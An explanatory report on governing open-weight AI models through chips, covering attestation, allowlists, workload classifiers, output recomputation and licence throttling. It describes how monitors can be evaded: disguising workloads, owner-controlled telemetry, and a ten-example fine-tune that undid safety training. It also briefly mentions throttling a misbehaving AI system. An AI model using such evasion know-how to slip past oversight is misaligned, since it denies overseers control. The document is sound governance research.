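# Open-weight AI models and the line between verified and unverified hardware

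## What are open weights, and what would make hardware verified?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have published such models. Once the files are released, copies spread to company servers, university clusters and private computers, and the developer cannot recall them.

Some proposals would govern AI through the chips it runs on. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas advanced AI chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this contrast as a reason to build governance functions into the hardware. In the strictest version, regulated chips run only models that an authority has registered and approved, and the rule covers all significant computing power. Every other model counts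 as unknown, including a modified copy of an approved one. Open weights are a problem for such a rule because the same file runs just as well on a chip that nobody checks.

### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model is a large network of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are billions of numbers, stored in files, that set the strengths of the connections between those units. A short program uses the weights to compute an output from an input. Anyone who has the files, the program and a suitable chip can run the model.

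During training, the developer feeds the network examples, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. The developer therefore pays for training once, and the resulting weights are files that cost almost nothing to copy.

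Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples from one field. The running example comes from the radiation oncology department at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. Hou, Bert and colleagues (*Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, 2025) fine-tuned a Meta model with 8 billion weights on 14,479 of the department's physician letters. The run took about 58 hours on two workstation graphics cards inside the hospital. Five physicians then assessed the model's letters for ten test cases and rated their practical benefit at 3.4 out of 4 on average.

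Two techniques made this cheap. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W₁ = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. The Erlangen team set r to 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the correction then holds 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers, against 16.8 million in the original, or about 1.6%. The hospital ends up with Meta's public files plus a small private one, and it can merge the two into a new model if it likes.

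The other technique is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, saw no loss of performance from quantisation in their early experiments. They adapted an eight-billion-weight model to London scan reports on a single GeForce RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, but they say most UK hospitals probably don't have even one of these.

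A hospital might run its own model instead of renting a better one from a large company, mostly for privacy, since renting would mean sending patient data outside the building. A smaller model can also perform better if it is adapted to the task. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a study with records from a Swiss hospital, a fine-tuned model outperformed larger ones that had received only instructions and examples. On-site models also seem to save time, at least in tests. When Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, gave six emergency physicians in Seoul drafts from an on-site model, the median time to write a note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

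*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* surveyed users at a German university hospital that runs a language model for 322 users on its own machines. Most respondents were happy with the model's speed and reliability, but the paper concluded that a single hospital cannot match the servers of a company like OpenAI.

### Open weights, open source and access through a server

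People often call open-weight models "open source", but most are not. Anyone who has a program's source code can read, change and rebuild the program. Weights are the numbers that a training process produces, and nobody can reconstruct that process from them alone. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore requires open-source AI to include the complete code for training and running the system, information about the training data, and the parameters, all under suitable terms. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, both because Meta withholds the training code and because it attaches restrictive licence conditions.

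At the other end are models that users can reach only through a company's servers, using an app or a programming interface (API). Because the weights never leave the company, it can monitor use, refuse requests, and repair or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently discovered people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. Meta can't monitor how people use its open-weight models on their own workstations in the same way.

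A developer cannot take back weights it has released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, since the owner of a closed model can still open it later but no one can reverse an open release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users but does little to stop anyone who has already saved the files.

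*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the hosting site Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, with users increasingly uploading their own adaptations. The best open-weight models are close to the state of the art. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, citing the British government's AI institute.

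### The parts a chip needs in order to prove anything

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, which make up most of training and inference. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units are familiar examples. Workstation and gaming cards are smaller but do the same arithmetic.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing a single bit yields a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first, so a hash can be used to identify one exact file.

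A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed a message and that it has not changed since.

The root of trust is the small piece of hardware that all the other checks depend on, because nothing beneath it can check it. When the machine starts, the root of trust verifies the signature on the first piece of software. That software then verifies the next piece, and so on. Engineers call this secure boot.

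Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, divides the process among three parties. An "attester" produces the evidence, a "verifier" checks it against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide what to do. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system may decline to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

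A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine while they are in use. Cloud companies offer it so that customers can process data without the company being able to read it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that today's versions do not protect against an untrusted operator who has unsupervised physical access to the chip. This is a problem for a hard line between verified and unverified hardware, because that rule has to restrain the chip's owner.

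### Identity, location and workload

"Verified hardware" can mean hardware that proves any of three quite different things.

Identity is the simplest property to verify. The chip holds a private key, and the authority keeps a register of public keys. When the chip signs a fresh challenge, the authority can check the signature against the register to confirm that the reply came from that particular chip. The reply doesn't show what the chip has been doing.

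Verifying a chip's location also requires a clock. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds means the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has stolen the key and answers from elsewhere.

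Proofs about a chip's workload, meaning what it is computing, vary in strength. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a count of the operations performed, a classification of the work (AI or not, training or deployment), and detailed verification of properties of the model or its training data. A hard line needs the last kind because it depends on which model is running. Ordinary attestation does not provide this automatically. According to the technical draft *draft mihalcea seat use cases*, attestation evidence can cover firmware, operating system, application code and security settings. But weights are data that an application loads, so they appear in the evidence only if someone has designed the system to measure them.

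The server in Erlangen could therefore prove its identity and location and still be running any software.

### What a hard line would demand

In the table below, "verified" means the hardware can prove to the authority what workload it is running. Suppose the authority has approved Meta's original model but does not know about the hospital's version.

| | Known model | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|
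| **Verified hardware** | The chip confirms the match and runs the model. The hospital can use Meta's original files. | The chip refuses. The hospital's adapted model stays off until the authority approves it. |
| **Unverified hardware** | The model is allowed, but nobody can confirm that it is the one running. The hospital has to replace its cards or bring them under the scheme. | The rule forbids the run, and no chip enforces it. The authority has to keep such hardware too scarce to matter. |

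The hospital's case falls in the upper right. The hospital has done nothing sinister, but the chip recognizes its model no better than one retrained to help with weapons. The hospital could apply for approval and submit a hash, which would reveal nothing about its patients. However, the hash would show the authority only that the file is unfamiliar. To judge the model, the authority would have to test it, and the weights might reproduce some of the private patient details that the Erlangen team left in the training letters. Testing inside a trusted execution environment could help, because the tester would not need to see the weights. But the hospital would have to seek approval again after every retraining.

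The lower left cell, an approved model on an unverified card, is still a risk because the owner can swap in another model a minute later and no outsider will notice. A hard line therefore cannot allow much unverified hardware, even where everyone claims to be running approved models.

The scheme works only if the chip can both identify the model and block it from running, and the amount of computing power not covered by the rule is too small to matter.

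Recognition means matching the arithmetic on the chip to an entry on the authority's allowlist, a list of what may run, and refusing everything else. An unmodified file is easy to check against its hash. But the chip's circuits process streams of unlabeled numbers, and people often adapt, compress and merge models, which changes their hashes.

Attestation only reports what a chip is running, so refusing to run a model requires a separate ability. A chip could accurately report that it is running the hospital's unapproved model and keep running it. Proposed designs such as licences that expire after a set amount of computation would stop a chip, but these licences limit how much the chip computes, regardless of which model it runs.

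The remaining condition concerns hardware that never takes part. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate task. Inspectors must check the uses of computing power that states declare, and also establish that no one is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. The paper considers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, whereas the Erlangen work needed two cards for less than three days. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming cards from monitoring to protect privacy, but Barlow and colleagues did their work on a card of that class.

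This does not rule out a hard line, since the largest open-weight models are far more demanding. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which most individuals lack. The amount of unverified hardware an authority can tolerate depends on the size of the model it wants to stop.

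## Can a chip tell which model it is running?

A chip can refuse unknown models only if it can recognise the approved ones, and today's accelerators can't. When the hospital server in Erlangen drafts a letter, its ordinary processor copies the weights into the graphics card's memory, then sends the card a long queue of small programs. A typical program multiplies the block of numbers at one memory address by the block at another and writes the result somewhere else. Nothing in the queue identifies the numbers as Llama, the hospital's version of Llama, or part of a weather forecast.

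A single chip doesn't hold all the weights of a large model. Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least six of them. Operators commonly cut each weight matrix into slices and give every chip one slice of every layer. Different clusters may cut the same matrices differently, so chips running the same model can receive quite different blocks of numbers.

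*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both classifying a chip's work and verifying it as unsolved problems. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that a cloud provider largely cannot check which model a customer has deployed without looking at the customer's confidential code or data. The chip's own reports don't solve this problem, because current GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust (Saleh K., *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026).

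### Matching the exact file

Hashing works very well for an unmodified file. A hash from the common SHA-256 function is 32 bytes, so an allowlist with two million entries would fill 64 megabytes. An ordinary processor can hash the 16 gigabytes of an eight-billion-weight model in under a minute.

But people often modify models for ordinary reasons. If the Erlangen team merges its LoRA correction into Meta's weights, the hash changes. If it then quantises the result to fit a smaller card, the hash changes again, and a different quantisation tool would produce yet another hash. Even saving identical weights in another file format gives a new hash.

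Gomes counted more than two million public models on Hugging Face. Reviewing each one for an hour would take about a thousand people a year. The count also leaves out models that are never posted publicly, including the hospital's. An exact list would therefore mostly shut out people who have done nothing wrong, unless the authority approved files nearly as fast as people made them, in which case approval wouldn't mean much.

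One way to soften the rule would be to tolerate small changes. The hospital can leave its correction unmerged, so that Meta's original file still matches the list and only a small extra file is unknown. But the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour, and small changes can do damage. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

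Knowing what a chip is running also takes some engineering beyond hashing a file. An authority could divide each approved file into small blocks and hash every block, so that a chip could check its own part of the model without seeing the rest. But a hash taken at loading time doesn't show what the memory holds an hour later, so a trusted mechanism must link those blocks to the computation that follows. Trusted execution environments are the obvious candidate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges that using them to verify workloads for a regulator still needs research and development. He cites a 2025 report that the GPU versions did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had said it would add this.

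### Testing whether one model descends from another

If exact matching is too strict, an authority could instead check whether a model was derived from an approved one. This is fairly easy if the authority has both sets of weights and the user is honest. Subtracting one of Meta's matrices from the hospital's merged version leaves only the LoRA correction, BA.

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions. BA has a rank of at most 32, the width the team chose, whereas the difference between two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would almost certainly have a rank of 4,096. Storing the merged weights at 16 bits adds rounding noise, but 32 strong directions should usually stand out above it. Quantisation is also recognisable, because simple rounding moves each weight by at most half a rounding step.

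These comparisons need full access to both files and a claim about which parent model to test. An ordinary processor next to the chip could run them before the weights are loaded, preferably inside a trusted execution environment so that the hospital doesn't have to show its model to anyone. Full fine-tuning is harder to test this way because it can change every weight in every direction, so the verifier has to judge whether the two models are more similar than chance would explain.

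Tests based on a model's outputs alone usually check only whether two models are the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two such tests from 2025. One, by Gao and colleagues, takes samples of text from a suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model and tests whether both come from the same distribution. The other, by Zhu and colleagues, draws one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then checks where the service's words rank among the copy's predictions. A fine-tuned version of the model should fail both tests, since its owner trained it to answer differently.

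A test that uses outputs to tell whether one model descends from another would have to look for leftover similarity instead. Similarity is harder to interpret, because unrelated models learn from much of the same web text and sometimes from each other's answers. The error rate would therefore depend heavily on which unrelated models the testers used for comparison.

Even a perfect test of descent could not separate harmless modified models from dangerous ones. The hospital's letter-writing model and a copy retrained to help with weapons could both descend from the same Llama file. Approving the whole family would allow both, while approving only the parent would again exclude the hospital's model. Descent is more useful for triage, such as deciding which existing safety tests an authority should repeat on a modified model.

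### What a chip's power use gives away

Evidence about which model a chip is running can come from the model's file or from the chip's physical behaviour. Workload classification uses signals such as power draw, temperature and memory traffic to work out what kind of job the chip is doing.

Papers on AI governance often quote an accuracy of 95% for identifying what a chip is running, based on data from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster. Ansari gives this as the accuracy of "identifying AI training", but the original experiment measured how accurately a classifier could tell 26 types of neural network apart. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released the data, which included 3,430 labelled jobs. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy above 95% on the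 same data. Every labelled job was a neural network in training, so the classifier never had to separate AI training from other work.

The figure may also overstate how well the method works. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 individual GPU records into training and test sets but don't mention keeping records from the same job together. If records from one job ended up in both sets, the test was easier than it looks. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that researchers mostly generated such data by running standardised jobs themselves on few hardware configurations, which makes it tidier than data from a commercial data centre.

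In one way, the MIT result is closer to recognising a model than the usual retelling suggests, since it distinguishes between designs. But the hospital's merged model has exactly the same design as Meta's and performs the same multiplications in the same order on slightly different numbers.

More recent studies do separate training from other work. Training has a physical signature because each step includes a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, and an update that changes them, while inference has neither. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it had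 not seen before. Its success on unseen models is useful for policing training, but it also means the classifier relies on patterns that models share, not on ones that would identify the model on the chip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second. Its classifier separated training from all other workloads with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU types. A classifier fitted to one data-centre chip worked well on others, but one fitted to a consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre hardware. The readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an external probe for this reason, but a probe needs physical access to the machine. Deliberately disguising the workload lowered detection in both studies. Detection fell to about 43% in Rahman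 and Tajdari's hardest case, while an extra check brought it back to at least 98% in Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case.

Both studies are about detecting hidden training. A rule about open-weight models must also cover inference, because somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train anything. These classifiers use the same label, "inference", for a chip running an approved model and a chip running a forbidden one.

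### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

Suppose a classifier could recognise prohibited work directly, flagging 95% of prohibited workloads and clearing 95% of permitted ones. Suppose also that 1 workload in 1,000 is prohibited.

Out of 100,000 workloads, 100 are prohibited and the classifier flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are permitted, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, or 4,995. An inspector therefore receives 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are real:

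95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 investigations would target someone who had followed the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's baseline catches 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. If a rule banned training outright and 1 workload in 1,000 were training, about 3% of the alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, a classifier that catches 95% of violations could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 permitted workloads. An operator can reduce false alarms by moving the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more violations.

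If a second test were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 27% of the workloads that failed both would be violations. But unusual, legitimate work is likely to fail both tests, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

The most direct evidence that a chip ran a particular model comes from running that model again. The operator declares a model and keeps a record of the model's prompts and answers. A verifier feeds a sample of these to a trusted copy of the declared model and checks whether that copy would have produced the same answers.

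A test that requires identical text doesn't work. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt with all deliberate randomness switched off.

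Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far apart the two computations are. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. In a common form of sampling, the software adds random noise to those scores and picks the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it. Let p be the token the operator reported and v the token the verifier would have picked. The difference is

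δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

where ℓ is a token's score in the trusted copy, g is its noise and T, the temperature, sets how much the noise counts. If both sides pick the same token, δ is zero. If rounding tipped a near-tie, δ is small. A large δ means the trusted copy would not have come close to picking the reported token. The verifier caps extreme values, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest machines produce.

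With the seed fixed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test detected a model quantised to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A second version, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens for the same result. But the fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote the text.

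Smaller deviations are harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two types of GPU, the normal range widened, and for one Qwen model the test had difficulty detecting a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Swapping in a different model should usually be far easier to detect. A light fine-tune could be harder to distinguish from the original model, particularly on prompts unrelated to the new training.

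Checking costs much less than generating, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the speed advantage at 3 to 10 times. Nor does the verifier have to check everything. If a fraction f of the recorded answers came from another model, and each check reliably exposes a wrong answer, then n random checks catch at least one with probability

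1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1%, 300 checks give about a 95% chance.

Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee but is much slower. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

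For Erlangen, recomputation would be technically straightforward but awkward, because the verifier would need the hospital's own weights and prompts full of patient information. A trusted machine inside the hospital could do the checking and release only a pass or a fail. Someone would still have to approve the hospital's model first, since recomputation only confirms that the declared model produced the answers.

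### Proving that nothing else ran

All of this evidence supports claims about what the chip did run, such as "this letter came from model A". A hard line also requires evidence that the chip ran nothing except approved models. Checking more letters can't provide it, because the sampling formula covers only answers that the operator recorded. A second model whose answers never enter the record would go unnoticed.

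To support a negative claim, the verifier has to account for all of the chip's time. It works out how much computing the declared work needed and compares that with how much the chip did, or could have done. Any excess could have been used for undeclared work.

The Erlangen hardware shows how complete such an account has to be. Two cards provide 1,440 card-hours in a 30-day month. The whole fine-tuning run took about 58 hours on both cards, or 116 card-hours, so a gap of just over 8% in the month's account would leave room for it. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, a 1% gap would leave room for 72,000 chip-hours in the same month.

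*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a record of power draw, without trying to identify the kind of work. According to a later paper by Kimpson, the limit tightens sharply once the verifier can re-run the declared work. Re-running the work therefore also helps establish what a chip is not running, because it shows how much of the power draw the declared model explains.

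That later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), tests a check that comes closer to what a hard line needs. The verifier records the current a GPU draws during each kind of work the operator has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the current doesn't match those recordings. The check needs no examples of prohibited work. On one H200, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

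According to the paper, a single alarm is weak evidence of the true rate. If the rate it implies were accurate, though, 10,000 such chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

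This method is also an allowlist, but it uses electrical recordings instead of hashes. It has a similar weakness, because the verifier has to record every permitted activity. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. When Kimpson used idle time in setting the alarm threshold but left it out of the recordings that defined normal work, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so to the verifier it would have seemed to be working perfectly. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor from time to time with known prohibited work.

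The experiment covered one GPU and one small model of 168 million weights. The method was also less reliable on other days when it relied on a recording from a single session, and in a rough check it flagged 29% of the same declared work. A commercial server with dozens of models and changing demand would need many more recordings, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

The study also did not test a swap between two models of the same design. The hospital's version of Llama would probably draw current in much the same pattern as Meta's, so the check might well miss a swap between them. Catching it would require both recomputed samples, to identify the model that produced the recorded answers, and a count showing that those answers account for all the time the chip spent generating text. Some designs would assign this record-keeping to a guarantee processor, a second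 chip that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip, but Ansari places these at the research and development stage too. Without one, Erlangen would have to log every letter and every idle hour, and let an outsider keep a probe on its power cables.

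## Can a chip be made to refuse an unapproved model?

Data-centre chips already refuse some software. An Nvidia H100 won't start if Nvidia hasn't signed its firmware (the low-level code that operates the chip), even if the owner wants it to. The chip doesn't check models this way, so it will run any weights its owner loads. Several designs would extend the check to weights, or get a similar result by rationing the chip's computing power.

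### What a data-centre chip checks today

Ansari describes how Nvidia fuses keys onto each H100 in the factory. These keys anchor the chip's root of trust. When the server starts, secure boot checks the firmware's signature before any of it runs. Some chips also have rollback protection, which rejects firmware with a lower version number than the one held in secure memory. Without it, an owner could install an older signed version with a known flaw.

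Nvidia's version of a trusted execution environment is a mode called confidential computing. According to Nvidia, a chip in this mode performs a measured boot, which records hashes of the software as it loads. The chip then opens a secure connection to its driver, the program that the server's ordinary processor uses to control it. The driver runs inside a trusted execution environment on that processor.

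An outside checker can now verify the chip's measurements. A developer's forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the steps. The checker generates a random number and asks for a report, and the chip returns signed measurements. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. The checker confirms that the chip's certificate is valid and that the signature matches it, then compares the measurements with reference values. Nvidia runs a remote service for this comparison. Intel, whose own attestation service works alongside Nvidia's, calls the reference values "golden measurements".

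Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields the checker gets back, including the driver version (such as 550.90.07), the version of the card's start-up firmware, and a "success" or "fail" for the match with the reference values. These fields describe the software that runs the card, not the model's weights.

Ansari's concern that GPU attestation did not cover several chips at once is now partly out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that protect multiple GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. In these systems, a GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but the attestation still measures only the software loaded at launch.

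Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. The system's only open-source component is one module of the driver, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

A hospital that rents a server can read the report before it sends any patient letters. If the hospital owns the server, only the hospital can demand the report. But the hospital is then also the party that a hard line is supposed to restrain, and it can leave the mode off.

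### What a model allowlist would add

To enforce an allowlist, a trusted component has to hash the weights as they load, look up the hash in a current signed list, and stop the chip if there is no match. The owner must also be unable to switch the component off.

Some of the technology for this exists. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's approach, hardware keys sign a record of the software first loaded and a session key, which then signs any data or code loaded afterwards. An auditor with the complete logs could therefore see which weights were loaded. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer can always use different software that keeps no record.

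Some chips already refuse unapproved software. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose chips prevent the installation of unauthorised apps. The report outlines something similar for data-centre chips. A hardened security module would block the chip unless its firmware, software and, where the rules required one, operating licence were valid and up to date.

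### Licences that run out

Offline licensing avoids having to recognise models by limiting how much a chip can compute. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a signed message that allows one chip, identified by a device number, to do a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that nobody can alter. Each licence also has a higher serial number than the last, which stops anyone from using the same one twice.

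The meter can count clock cycles, energy, memory traffic or arithmetic operations. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows the GPU. In a version from RAND that Ansari describes, the GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the Erlangen fine-tuning run would take about 5,800 hours (roughly eight months) instead of 58. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would write one every two seconds.

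Intel's On Demand scheme already does something similar by charging customers to unlock features built into its processors. Licences for AI chips could be delivered on physical media, so they would work in data centres with no internet connection.

The meter and throttle can be built into a chip's firmware or its circuits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports an estimate that a firmware version could be ready within a year on existing chips, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. For new chips, Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the circuit, each able to halt a piece of essential logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

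Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing each licence only if there is evidence that the owner followed the rules during the last period. Licensing would then work as a delayed refusal, where an unapproved model runs until the licence expires and the authority declines to issue another.

The size of the licence determines how much forbidden work chips can do before anyone can refuse to renew it. With a week's licence, the Erlangen run would finish with more than four days to spare, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 1.68 million chip-hours available. Daily licences would reduce this to 240,000, but a fault in the renewal system could then stop every chip within a day. O'Gara and colleagues say that how much work each licence should allow is still an open question.

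Throttling could also be more selective. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language-model workloads. Cutting one type of on-chip memory to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while the model was processing a prompt, but made almost no difference while it was generating an answer. Slowing access to the same memory mainly reduced performance while the model was generating an answer. The changes took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond on such a chip, and needed very little extra circuitry.

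These results come from a simulator, and an 80% cut leaves a chip running at a fifth of its speed. Ma and Forzani mainly want to slow down an AI system that might be misbehaving, so that people have time to investigate. They leave the decision about when to throttle to another mechanism, and that decision is the difficult part of enforcing a hard line between verified and unverified hardware.

### A second processor that guards the first

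A more ambitious design passes all of the AI chip's traffic through a second chip, the guarantee processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls this design FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip working, even with sophisticated physical tampering. It also requires that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

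The guarantee processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. An interlock prevents the AI chip from executing any instruction the guarantee processor hasn't permitted. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Most of Petrie and colleagues' example rules concern training, such as a cap on the total computation in one run. The same mechanism could enforce a model allowlist. The weights have to pass through the guarantee processor on their way in, so it could hash each block and withhold permission if the hash is not on the list. The instructions that follow would also pass through it. If the Erlangen cards had such a processor, the hospital's merged model would fail this check and the cards would sit idle.

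Rules would arrive as firmware updates signed by at least k of n authorised parties. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three must sign. Any three can then impose a rule, and any three can block one by refusing. If four must sign, imposing a rule is harder, but two governments can block it. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 parties. A high k would protect chip owners from arbitrary new restrictions, but because an allowlist needs constant additions, it would also make it easier for a minority to keep a harmless model off the list.

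Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months to keep working. They worry that governments could use these compulsory updates to tighten the rules without limit, so they propose letting any chip revert to a permanently approved minimal rule, such as a maximum number of connected chips. This would sensibly protect owners, but it would defeat a strict ban on unapproved models, because a chip under the minimal rule could run any model that fits on the permitted number of chips.

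Quantisation makes such a cap weaker than it looks. Meta's 405-billion-weight model needs six H200s at 16 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it takes up about 203 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two.

The enclosure is a difficult piece of engineering. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell enclosures for small cryptographic processors with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these products, though someone did break an older IBM model. But an AI chip gives off far more heat. For heat flow q through a wall of thickness L, area A and conductivity k, the temperature difference is

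ΔT = qL / (kA)

Petrie and colleagues calculate that 700 watts passing through 2 centimetres of copper over an 820-square-millimetre die would create a temperature difference of about 42°C across the copper. The die would therefore reach 62°C even if the outside of the copper stayed at 20°C. That is workable but leaves less room for hotter chips. GPUs also fail often, and a technician can't easily replace a part inside a box that destroys its contents when opened.

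Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but not that it can be secure enough without making the chips too expensive or too slow. They described an effort to build a proof of concept that would cost less than $5,000 per unit and was not meant to meet the full security requirements.

### Weights that run only on approved chips

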